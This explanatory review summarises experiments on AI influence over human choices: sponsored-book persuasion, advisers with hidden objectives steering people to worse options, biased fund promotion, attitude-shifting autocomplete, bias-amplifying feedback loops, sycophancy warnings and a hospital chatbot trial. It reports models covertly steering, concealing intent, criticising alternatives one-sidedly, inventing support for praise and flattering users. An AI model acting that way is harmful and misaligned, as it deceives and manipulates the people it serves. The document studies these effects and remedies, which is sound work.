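The researchers used three AI models, which all had to agree, to classify every description in the three persuasion groups. When a model was told to persuade but not told to hide it, it wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others. Superlatives or emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and links to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often. The other books were 55 points more likely to come with caveats and 42 points more likely to get a flat description that gave no reason to read them.

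Most of this steering did not depend on demonstrably false statements. Praise that contradicted the catalogue, such as an invented award, was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. But the descriptions were not all accurate, because the models also made plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalogue did not support. These claims were 43 points more common for sponsored books.

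Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model criticised or neglected the alternatives. Conversations that gave caveats only for the other books were 21 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than conversations that treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points when the model described the other books flatly and 12 points when it made personal appeals for the sponsored ones. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, and a reader who already seemed interested in a sponsored book might have prompted the model to use more of them, so these figures are only associations. Still, they suggest that an audit should examine what a model writes about the options it does not recommend. Pradhan and colleagues found similar one-sided criticism in models that had no instructions to steer anyone.

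### Whether people valued the books

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction, reasoning that people talked into a book they did not want would have taken the money.

The result also shows how little was at stake. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar. Many of them may have had no strong preference between the books, and a few sentences can easily tip such a choice. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid participants the retail price, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

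The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, 3.2 points in the placement group and 1.2 points in the search group, though the last drop was not statistically significant. Most people who had kept a book still kept it. But they could exchange it only for the dollar, not for another book, so some may have regretted their choice but kept the book because they valued it at more than $1.

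### Steering people toward worse options

A randomly sponsored book is no worse on average than any other, so this experiment could not measure harm to readers. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people options that were worse by design. Each of their 233 participants considered three hypothetical problems, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a fight with a close friend). Every problem had one best option and three inferior ones. An inferior product might lock the buyer into a subscription, and an inferior response to a fight might be blaming oneself.

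Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two inferior options and none for the best. A third had the same objective and a list of established influence tactics, such as creating urgency or guilt.

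The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two steering advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by about five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial problems and 20 for emotional ones. The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect, so a company could produce it without expertise in manipulation.

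Part of the harm from the steering advisers was that people lost the good advice a neutral adviser would have given. In the 2025 version of the paper, the neutral adviser led people to switch to the best option in 32% of financial cases, compared with about 5% for either steering adviser. Comparing users of a steering adviser with people who had no adviser would not reveal this loss.

Most participants still called the steering advisers helpful. For financial problems, 87% found the adviser helpful when it had only the hidden objective and 79% when it also had the tactics, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. For emotional problems, 87% found it helpful with only the objective and 76% with the tactics as well, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser. A satisfaction survey could therefore give good results while the advice worked against users, much as OpenAI's A/B test gave good results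 before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the differences between these percentages are imprecise.

### A fund that is worse in every outcome

The inferior options in that study were inferior in the researchers' judgment. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used arithmetic to define the worse option. Their participants, whose pay depended on the result, first decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. Fund A charged 2 units of currency per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. The payout is

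**payout = (x − c) × (1 − f) × G**

where x is the amount invested per period, c the purchase fee, f the percentage fee and G the index's accumulated growth. G is the same for both funds, so the fund with the larger (x − c) × (1 − f) pays more whatever the index does. For someone who invests 100 units per period, that figure is 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for Fund B. For someone who invests 45, it is 39.1 for Fund A and 37.8 for Fund B. The two funds would pay the same at about 66.7 units.

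Each fund has one fee that is lower than the other fund's, so an adviser can promote either by stressing a true fact. The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen fund but gave it no arguments. It mentioned the fees in about 91% of its conversations. In a separate test with neutral instructions, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time.

These are the shares of investors who chose the better fund:

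| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to promote a fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial adviser, paid to promote a fund | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised this share by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. Investors most often sent a single message, so the effects did not require a long conversation. The chatbot influenced people more than lay advisers did. It also appeared to influence them more than financial advisers did, but this is less certain because only 200 investors received advice from financial advisers.

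The chatbot changed the decisions of at least a quarter of investors, helping some and harming others. Comparing only the average results with and without the chatbot would show little of this, because about 61% of its users chose the better fund across both instructions, close to the 64% among investors without advice.

Knowing which fund was better gave people only limited protection against the chatbot's advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund when they had no advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. However, at the index's average growth rate, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units per period only about 6 pence, so investors had little reason to check the chatbot's arguments with a calculator. They might have done so before investing their actual savings.

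### Chatbots with no instructions to steer

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models what to promote. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) also tested unmodified versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used standard online search, two used the unmodified chatbots, and a fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive products within the budget.

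People who used any of the chatbots spent more than people who only searched. The difference was largest for the customised chatbot, at more than €1 per person, or about 7% of the budget. The items bought had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups, so the extra money did not seem to buy better quality. However, customer ratings are a crude measure of a T-shirt's durability.

Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending to both the products the chatbots selected and how they described them. Amazon's own search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. The customised chatbot also used slightly more positive and emotional language. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, it suggested "something that feels a little more premium". Participants trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and found the task harder with them, but generally found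 the advice helpful. They did not detect any manipulation, and the unmodified chatbots had not been instructed to manipulate them.

This is the most direct evidence here that an unintended tilt can affect what people buy. However, the experiment compared chatbots with a search page, not one version of a chatbot with another, so it does not show how much an update would change spending. Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* reports that, according to Walmart's chief executive, shoppers who used its AI assistant spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Those shoppers were not randomly assigned to use the assistant, and people who plan a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help.

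In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When every product had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. This preference disappeared when a competitor's customer rating was higher by less than 0.1 stars. Such a preference would redirect many purchases where products are nearly equal, but few where one is clearly better. A new company could lose most of its sales this way, even though buyers might lose little.

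Sellers can exploit such preferences without changing the model. In the same study, authoritative-sounding marketing copy, sometimes with invented clinical evidence, had the same effect on recommendations as 0.17 extra stars. An auditor who sees a model's recommendations change should therefore check whether the product pages have changed too.

### Noticing the steering

The detection figures in the book experiment are low mainly because most people didn't suspect any bias. To calculate *detection accuracy*, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias score zero. The persuasion group scored 17.9% because only 22.3% of people reported any bias, although the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time.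 When the model had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and the books they named were sponsored 68.0% of the time.

More people noticed the steering in an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products with an assistant based on GPT-4, which had instructions to steer them toward one product without lying. About 61% noticed, perhaps because a preference is easier to spot when there are only two products. Reversing the direction of the steering would still have changed the choices of about 36% of participants. The effect was weaker among people who had noticed, but still significant.

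How researchers ask also affects how many people seem to notice hidden motives. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about them, but some participants mentioned them anyway. For financial problems, 13% did so when the adviser had only a hidden objective, 29% when it also had the influence tactics, and none when it was neutral. The tactics appear to have made participants more suspicious of the adviser without making it clearly more effective. These figures are probably lower bounds, since some people may have had suspicions they did not mention.

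In the book experiment, telling the model to hide its intent cut detection accuracy roughly in half, but also reduced the selection rate from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still about 14 percentage points above the rate with placement alone.

### Labels and other remedies

Web search and social media companies commonly label paid content. Salvi and colleagues tested a strong form of this remedy for chatbots, with a warning before the conversation and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. Detection accuracy roughly doubled, to 35.1%, but 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book. This was 5.7 points lower than without labels, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1). Labels may therefore help somewhat, but they did not come close to removing the 34-point effect of persuasion. The labelled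 group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled group, so the two may have differed slightly for other reasons.

The labels may have had little effect because they did not change the models' arguments. The models used the same techniques in the labelled group as in the unlabelled one, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers who saw the label still had to work out how much to discount three enthusiastic sentences about one book and a lukewarm remark about another.

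Greubel and colleagues tested a less specific disclosure. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose, but they did not know which fund earned the bonus. They had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which way to adjust their choice. The disclosure made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence.

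Another approach is to change what the user asks for. Landes reports in *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers* that 15 of 23 models tested in research from Princeton and the University of Washington recommended expensive sponsored products over cheaper alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that when four such tests were repeated on twelve models, adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve, but did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The tests measured only the models' recommendations, so it is unclear how many people would think to add such a request or whether it would change what they buy.

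The need for remedies depends on how companies sell advertising, and Salvi and colleagues report that companies were still experimenting with this in early 2026. OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a last resort, and Google had been showing ads in its AI search summaries since 2024. An advertiser who pays for space beside an answer gets something like the placement in the book experiment, while one who can pay to change the answer itself gets something closer to the persuasion. The 61.2% is therefore evidence of what current models could do for an advertiser, not a description of any company's product.

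Ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal such a change. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), models instructed to serve ads while answering questions scored only about 2% lower on some benchmarks.

### From strong steering to a small tilt

Most of the effects in these experiments come from models that promoted their assigned option in nearly every conversation. A behavioural shift could be much weaker in either of two ways.

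First, a model might steer people just as strongly but less often. Suppose a shop's assistant describes books neutrally, as in the placement group, and after an update promotes the sponsored book in one conversation out of 20. If readers respond as they did in the experiment, the share who choose a sponsored book rises from 26.8% to 28.5% (26.8 + 0.05 × 34.4). That is about 17,000 more sponsored choices per million, but a study would need roughly 10,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 per group, which was enough for the large effects they sought.

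Second, a model might lean slightly in every conversation. The effect is harder to predict. When the persuasion was concealed, the descriptions were less lopsided, with sponsored books getting 29 extra words instead of 67, and the effect over placement alone fell from 34 to 14 points. Both fell by a little more than half, but a single comparison cannot show whether still weaker leans have proportionally smaller effects or none. The summaries that Giannouris and colleagues studied, in which favourable facts came first slightly more often, leaned far less than anything these experiments tested on people.

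Low stakes probably made people easier to steer, since they had little reason to compare the options. But Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, and an advertiser who promoted each book only to readers likely to enjoy it might have more success. These experiments don't show which difference matters more when people spend larger amounts of their own money.

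## How writing suggestions and repeated exchanges change judgments

A model can influence people without recommending anything, for example by offering to finish a sentence in an email or by giving hundreds of small answers that all lean slightly the same way. Studies of these effects have variously measured attitudes, judgments and decisions. An *attitude* is how far someone favours or opposes something, such as the death penalty. A *judgment* is an estimate or classification, such as whether a face looks sad, and often has a correct answer. A *decision* commits someone to an action, such as casting a vote. One of these can change without the others changing.

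### Writing with a biased assistant

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested autocomplete in two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. A second had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. As people typed, it suggested about 24 words at a time, which they could add to the essay by pressing the tab key. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

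Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) that people who wrote with an AI autocomplete assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote unaided. This is about an eighth of the scale's range. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a fixed list of arguments, so exposure to new arguments can't be the whole explanation.

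In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their views weeks earlier. People who wrote with a biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's, while the control group did not.

Most people who had the assistant denied that it had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

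The result agrees with an earlier experiment by one of the same researchers, Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. As in the book experiment, the researchers told the model which side to take, so an assistant with a slight lean might have less effect.

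### Why suggestions can matter even when people reject them

About 30% of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the others to begin with.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how writing suggestions change judgments. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing task, while replaying each person's session on screen, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking of ideas. Writers then spent their time judging the suggestions and building on them. They felt in full control because they could always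 edit the text.

In the logs, writers who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers' own choice of topic could explain some of that link, because the model based its suggestions on what they had already typed.

Williams-Ceci also mentions that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer their attitudes from it. The experiments could not tell these explanations apart.

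The text that people send can also change when their attitudes do not. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions. A model then wrote a paragraph from each person's input, which was a rating, some bullet points or a full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the text until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Some of the paragraphs may have needed no changes, but if a model slanted its paragraphs, writers who edit this rarely would correct little of the slant.

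### How an AI model amplified a small bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied the effect of hundreds of brief exchanges between people and AI. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

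The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad". When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy, matching the correct ones only 63% of the time. In an extreme case, the labels are random except that 53% of them are "more sad". A network that also answers "more sad" at random 53% of the time will match about 50.2% of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²). One that always answers "more sad" will match 53%, so training favours the constant answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on such labels, it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on the correct labels with the same 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points.

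Another 50 people then worked with the network trained on human answers. In each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the network's was different, compared with 11.3% for people who saw another person's answers.

People's first answers also changed, even though they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials with it, and 61.4% in the last block. That final rate was about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the network's 65%. People who worked with human answers showed no such change.

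Part of the network's influence came from being labelled as an AI. When the researchers presented its answers as another person's, people changed their own answers in only 16.8% of disagreements, and 55.3% of their first answers in the last block were "more sad". When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, people changed their answers in 31.8% of disagreements.

People sometimes absorb less of a bias. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. After each person had done 30 trials with it, people's own estimates averaged only about 2 points higher than before. In a longer follow-up with the same kind of algorithm, the induced bias averaged 5 points. An accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced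 them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence.

The third task used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants looked at sets of these images for a second and a half each. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing the images and in 38.2% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

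### Whether the loop continues

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such biases grow with each new model, because biased outputs influence people's decisions and the results enter the next model's data. Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of this process. They did not train a second network on the answers of people whom the first had influenced, so their experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink as people noticed their mistakes.

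The influence can also reduce bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose personality traits for men and women after reading short character descriptions from ChatGPT. Their choices became more stereotypical when the descriptions reinforced gender stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when the descriptions challenged them.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the effect outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecasts before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved toward the predictions of three language models, but also toward the truth. After accounting for the move toward the truth, Spiro found that a 10-point gap between the models and the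 community was associated with a move of only 0.2 points toward the models (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to the models, which were much less accurate than they were. Spiro also used predictions from later models, such as GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023.

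### Ordinary conversation without steering

The best evidence that a model's lean may not affect people comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the experiment on ordinary conversation that Pradhan and colleagues cite. In it, 1,523 Americans each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers chose models that had given especially conservative or especially liberal answers to survey questions about it. Participants who chatted with a model did so for three minutes before supporting or opposing the proposal.

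Some models were told to argue a side, and others were told only to stay on topic. Without instructions to argue, the models moved people by −0.2 percentage points, slightly away from the model's measured position (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). Instructions to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

The interval excludes the smallest effect the researchers defined in advance as meaningful, but it does not exclude smaller effects. Judging by how the study's other odds ratios convert to percentage points, the upper limit of 1.17 corresponds to about 1.4 points, close to the 1.5-point change in the running example.

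The models may also have shown little of their lean. Conversations without instructions ended on the side of the model's measured position only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when the model was told to argue. A lean in survey answers may therefore not appear in a short chat, in which case it cannot influence people.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) also found no significant overall change when it measured attitudes to self-driving cars after a conversation with an AI model. Most people moved by no more than one point on a seven-point scale. But the average would also stay the same if the model strengthened each person's existing view, moving supporters and opponents further apart.

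Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found evidence of this kind of reinforcement. People tried to work out a hidden number rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to give examples that fitted the user's current guess. Because users never saw examples that would have challenged their guess, they could become very confident on little evidence.

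### Warnings about bias

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling people about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, whether they were warned before they wrote or told immediately afterwards.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as an AI, the second warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third repeated that warning and added one about harm to relationships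 and well-being.

The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made them less inclined to use it again. But people who saw them remained about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

The warnings might still help a little. The confidence intervals for how much the two warnings reduced people's belief that they were right extended to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The study also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so the researchers could not measure how much influence the warnings could have removed.

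Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their banner visible throughout the conversation and it did not clearly help, though it did not refer to any particular reply. Like the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, the banner left the model's replies unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, for example so that it asks questions before validating the user's view.

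Users can also write down their own thoughts before they turn to AI, which is how Mor Naaman, who co-wrote the autocomplete study, works. This would avoid the interruptions that Bhat and colleagues observed, but these experiments did not test this approach.

### How long the changes last

Almost all of these studies measured people during a single session or straight after it:

| Study | What the researchers measured | When |
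|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitude to a social or political issue | After one essay |
| Glickman and Sharot | Judgments of faces, moving dots and likely financial managers | During one session |
| Spiro | Judgments of how likely events were | Before and at least two months after ChatGPT's launch |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Attitude to a proposed law or measure | After a three-minute chat |
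| Ibrahim and colleagues | Judgment of one's own behaviour, and intention to repair a relationship | After one chat |

None of these studies measured a decision with consequences beyond a small bonus. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people's minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For autocomplete to do that, a shift in attitude would have to last until election day and change how people vote. A half-point shift could move someone from "not sure" toward "yes", but would leave most people with firm views on the same side.

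Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single conversation to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of campaign advertisements usually do. Daily use of the same assistant might renew the effect before it fades. In the face experiment, the bias grew over 300 trials, but Glickman and Sharot did not retest the participants later, so it is unknown whether the bias lasted even a day.

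## How effects pass to other people and to automated systems

A model's advice can affect the decisions of people who never read it. A patient may repeat a chatbot's warning to a doctor, who may then prescribe a different drug or none. Software can also pass one model's text to another model, which approves or rejects something without a person reading either model's output. The best evidence about people comes from a hospital trial in China that measured real prescriptions, while the evidence about software comes almost entirely from decisions made in tests.

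### A chatbot before the appointment

Chen and colleagues ran their trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan Province in June 2025. Some patients who booked online received a link to a medical chatbot, on average a day before their appointment. The doctors did not know about the experiment, and a typical consultation lasted about nine minutes.

The researchers randomised in two layers. They first assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Then they gave each appointment with an exposed doctor a 50% chance of coming with the chatbot. This produced three groups of visits:

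| Group | Doctor | Chatbot offered to the patient | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

The treatment and control groups saw the same doctors, so the difference between the two groups measures the effect of offering the chatbot. Neither the control group nor the unexposed group had the chatbot, so any difference between those two groups would suggest that doctors had changed how they treated everyone.

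The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether each chatbot reply in the conversation logs recommended a test or treatment, and whether it gave a caution, such as a warning about side effects. A clean recommendation is one without any caution.

| Topic | Patient mentioned it | Chatbot mentioned it | Mentions with a caution | Clean recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 3.3% | 94.5% |
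| General medication | 11.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 19.1% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% |

The middle two columns are shares of all 1,192 exchanges, and the last two are shares of the chatbot's mentions of each topic. The chatbot usually brought up these topics itself, and it was far more cautious about medicines than about tests.

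Chen and colleagues attribute this tilt to legal risk. A developer could be blamed if its model recommended a harmful drug, while patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models. All six recommended tests cleanly in at least 92% of mentions, but their rate for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. This range suggests that caution depends on how developers build their models as well as on the medical evidence, but it does not show that legal risk is the reason. Part of the range comes from the classification, which counted GPT-4o's frequent phrase "the doctor may prescribe" as a clean recommendation.

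### What the doctors did

Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (95% confidence interval [CI] about 3.4 to 5.8) than the control group, 88.8% of whom received one. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points and those of antibiotics by 1.5. Diagnostic testing, which averaged 23%, rose by 2.7 points (95% CI about 1.1 to 4.3).

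The chatbot could affect these decisions only through what patients said or asked for. Among surveyed patients who had used it, 80.6% said they had told their doctor. The offer had larger effects among doctors who said that medical knowledge patients pick up elsewhere is "very helpful", reducing prescriptions by about 10 points and raising testing by about 9. Among the other doctors, the changes were 3.5 and 0.7 points. The doctors answered this survey after the experiment, so their experience during it may have influenced their answers.

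The trial compared having a chatbot with not having one, so it cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot's caution or show how much an update to the chatbot would change prescriptions. Patients who had described their symptoms to a chatbot may also have explained them better to the doctor, which alone could have changed their treatment. The main evidence that the content of the advice mattered is that prescriptions and tests moved in opposite directions, each in line with the chatbot's advice. To measure the effect of the caution directly, researchers would have to randomise patients between a more cautious and a less cautious version.

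### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

The 4.6 points are an *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of offering people a tool, whether or not they use it. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits in the treatment group, so the *take-up*, the share of people offered a tool who use it, was 17.1%.

Comparing users with non-users would not isolate the effect of using the chatbot, because users were younger than other patients and more often male, employed and on their first visit of the experiment. Doctors prescribed something at 81% of first visits, compared with 87% of all visits, so users might have received fewer prescriptions even without the chatbot.

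The random offer provides a better estimate. The average effect of the offer combines its effects on users and on everyone else:

**Effect of the offer = take-up × effect on users + (1 − take-up) × effect on non-users**

If the offer does nothing to people who ignore it, the last term is zero, and dividing the effect of the offer by the take-up gives the effect on users. That effect is about 27 percentage points for prescriptions (4.6 / 0.17) and about 16 points for testing (2.7 / 0.17). Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the random offer as the instrument.

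The calculation is valid only if the offer was random and no patient in the control group used the chatbot. The design ensured both, since each link worked for only one appointment. One patient's offer must also not have affected another patient's treatment, which the unexposed group helps to check.

The hardest assumption to verify is that the offer affected treatment only through use of the chatbot. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use it, which might have led some to prepare questions or consult a different AI model. If the message lowered prescriptions by one point among patients who never opened the chatbot, the effect on users would be about 22 points instead of 27 ((4.6 − 0.83 × 1) / 0.17).

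Even 22 points would be a large effect for such a brief intervention. In 81.5% of cases, the conversation was only one message and one reply. The 27-point estimate has a confidence interval of about 19 to 34 points, which accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

A hospital making a similar offer to similar patients should expect a change of about 4.6 points. The 27-point change applies to people who use the chatbot when offered it, and may not apply to the other 83% if they started using it. Low take-up also makes the effect of an offer harder to detect, so a trial needs many more participants.

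### Spillovers and persistence

Doctors who often see patients who bring the same AI advice might start to follow that advice with everyone. Statisticians call it interference when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome. Here, interference would have lowered prescriptions in the control group too, so comparing the treatment and control groups would have understated the chatbot's effect.

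Chen and colleagues found no sign of spillover. Patients in the control and unexposed groups received similar treatment, and the difference between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared once the experiment ended. The doctors worked in separate rooms and prescribing by the unexposed group remained stable, which makes it less likely that unexposed doctors hid a spillover by picking up habits from exposed colleagues.

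The result applies to a low level of exposure that lasted one month. Half of an exposed doctor's online bookings came with the chatbot, about 17% of those patients used it, and about a third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking online. This means only about 6% of an exposed doctor's patients would have used the chatbot. Doctors might respond differently if most of their patients arrived with similar advice.

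The effect on patients may have lasted longer. From October to December 2025, patients in the original treatment group were still 1.6 percentage points more likely than those in the control group to have a diagnostic test at a visit, but the evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval narrowly includes zero. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared. Some patients may have kept consulting other AI models, so the difference in testing may not be a lasting effect of one conversation.

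### Whether patients benefited

The trial does not show whether patients were better or worse off. Doctors in China have long overprescribed antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions would probably have been unnecessary, though others might have been useful. The extra tests may have found illnesses that doctors would otherwise have missed, or may have wasted money. Total spending did not detectably change, because patients spent less on medicines and apparently more on tests.

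Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant, and some may have stayed away because they felt better informed, not because they were healthier. Settling the question would require judging whether each prescription and test was appropriate, or following patients' health for longer.

The chatbot may also have weakened doctors' authority. In a survey, 84.5% of patients in the treatment group said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% in the other groups. But only 13% of patients responded, and hospital records showed no meaningful difference in how often patients bought the medicines or completed the tests doctors ordered.

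### Small shifts at a cutoff

The doctors could weigh what patients told them against their own judgment, but software often has no such step. If a program acts on every recommendation a model makes, adherence is 100%. In the running example, a rise from 55% to 60% in how often a model recommends option A would change 50,000 decisions per million instead of 15,000.

Many programs use a model's score instead of its recommendation, and accept anything above a cutoff. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the cutoff is c standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every score by δ standard deviations, the effect is the same as lowering the cutoff by δ:

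**New pass rate = 1 − Φ(c − δ)**

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. With a pass rate of 10%, c is 1.28. Raising every score by 0.1 standard deviations gives 1 − Φ(1.18), or about 11.9%. The same shift has different effects at other cutoffs:

| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Extra passes per 10,000 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | about 400 | 8% |
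| 10% | 11.9% | about 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 1.3% | about 30 | 30% |

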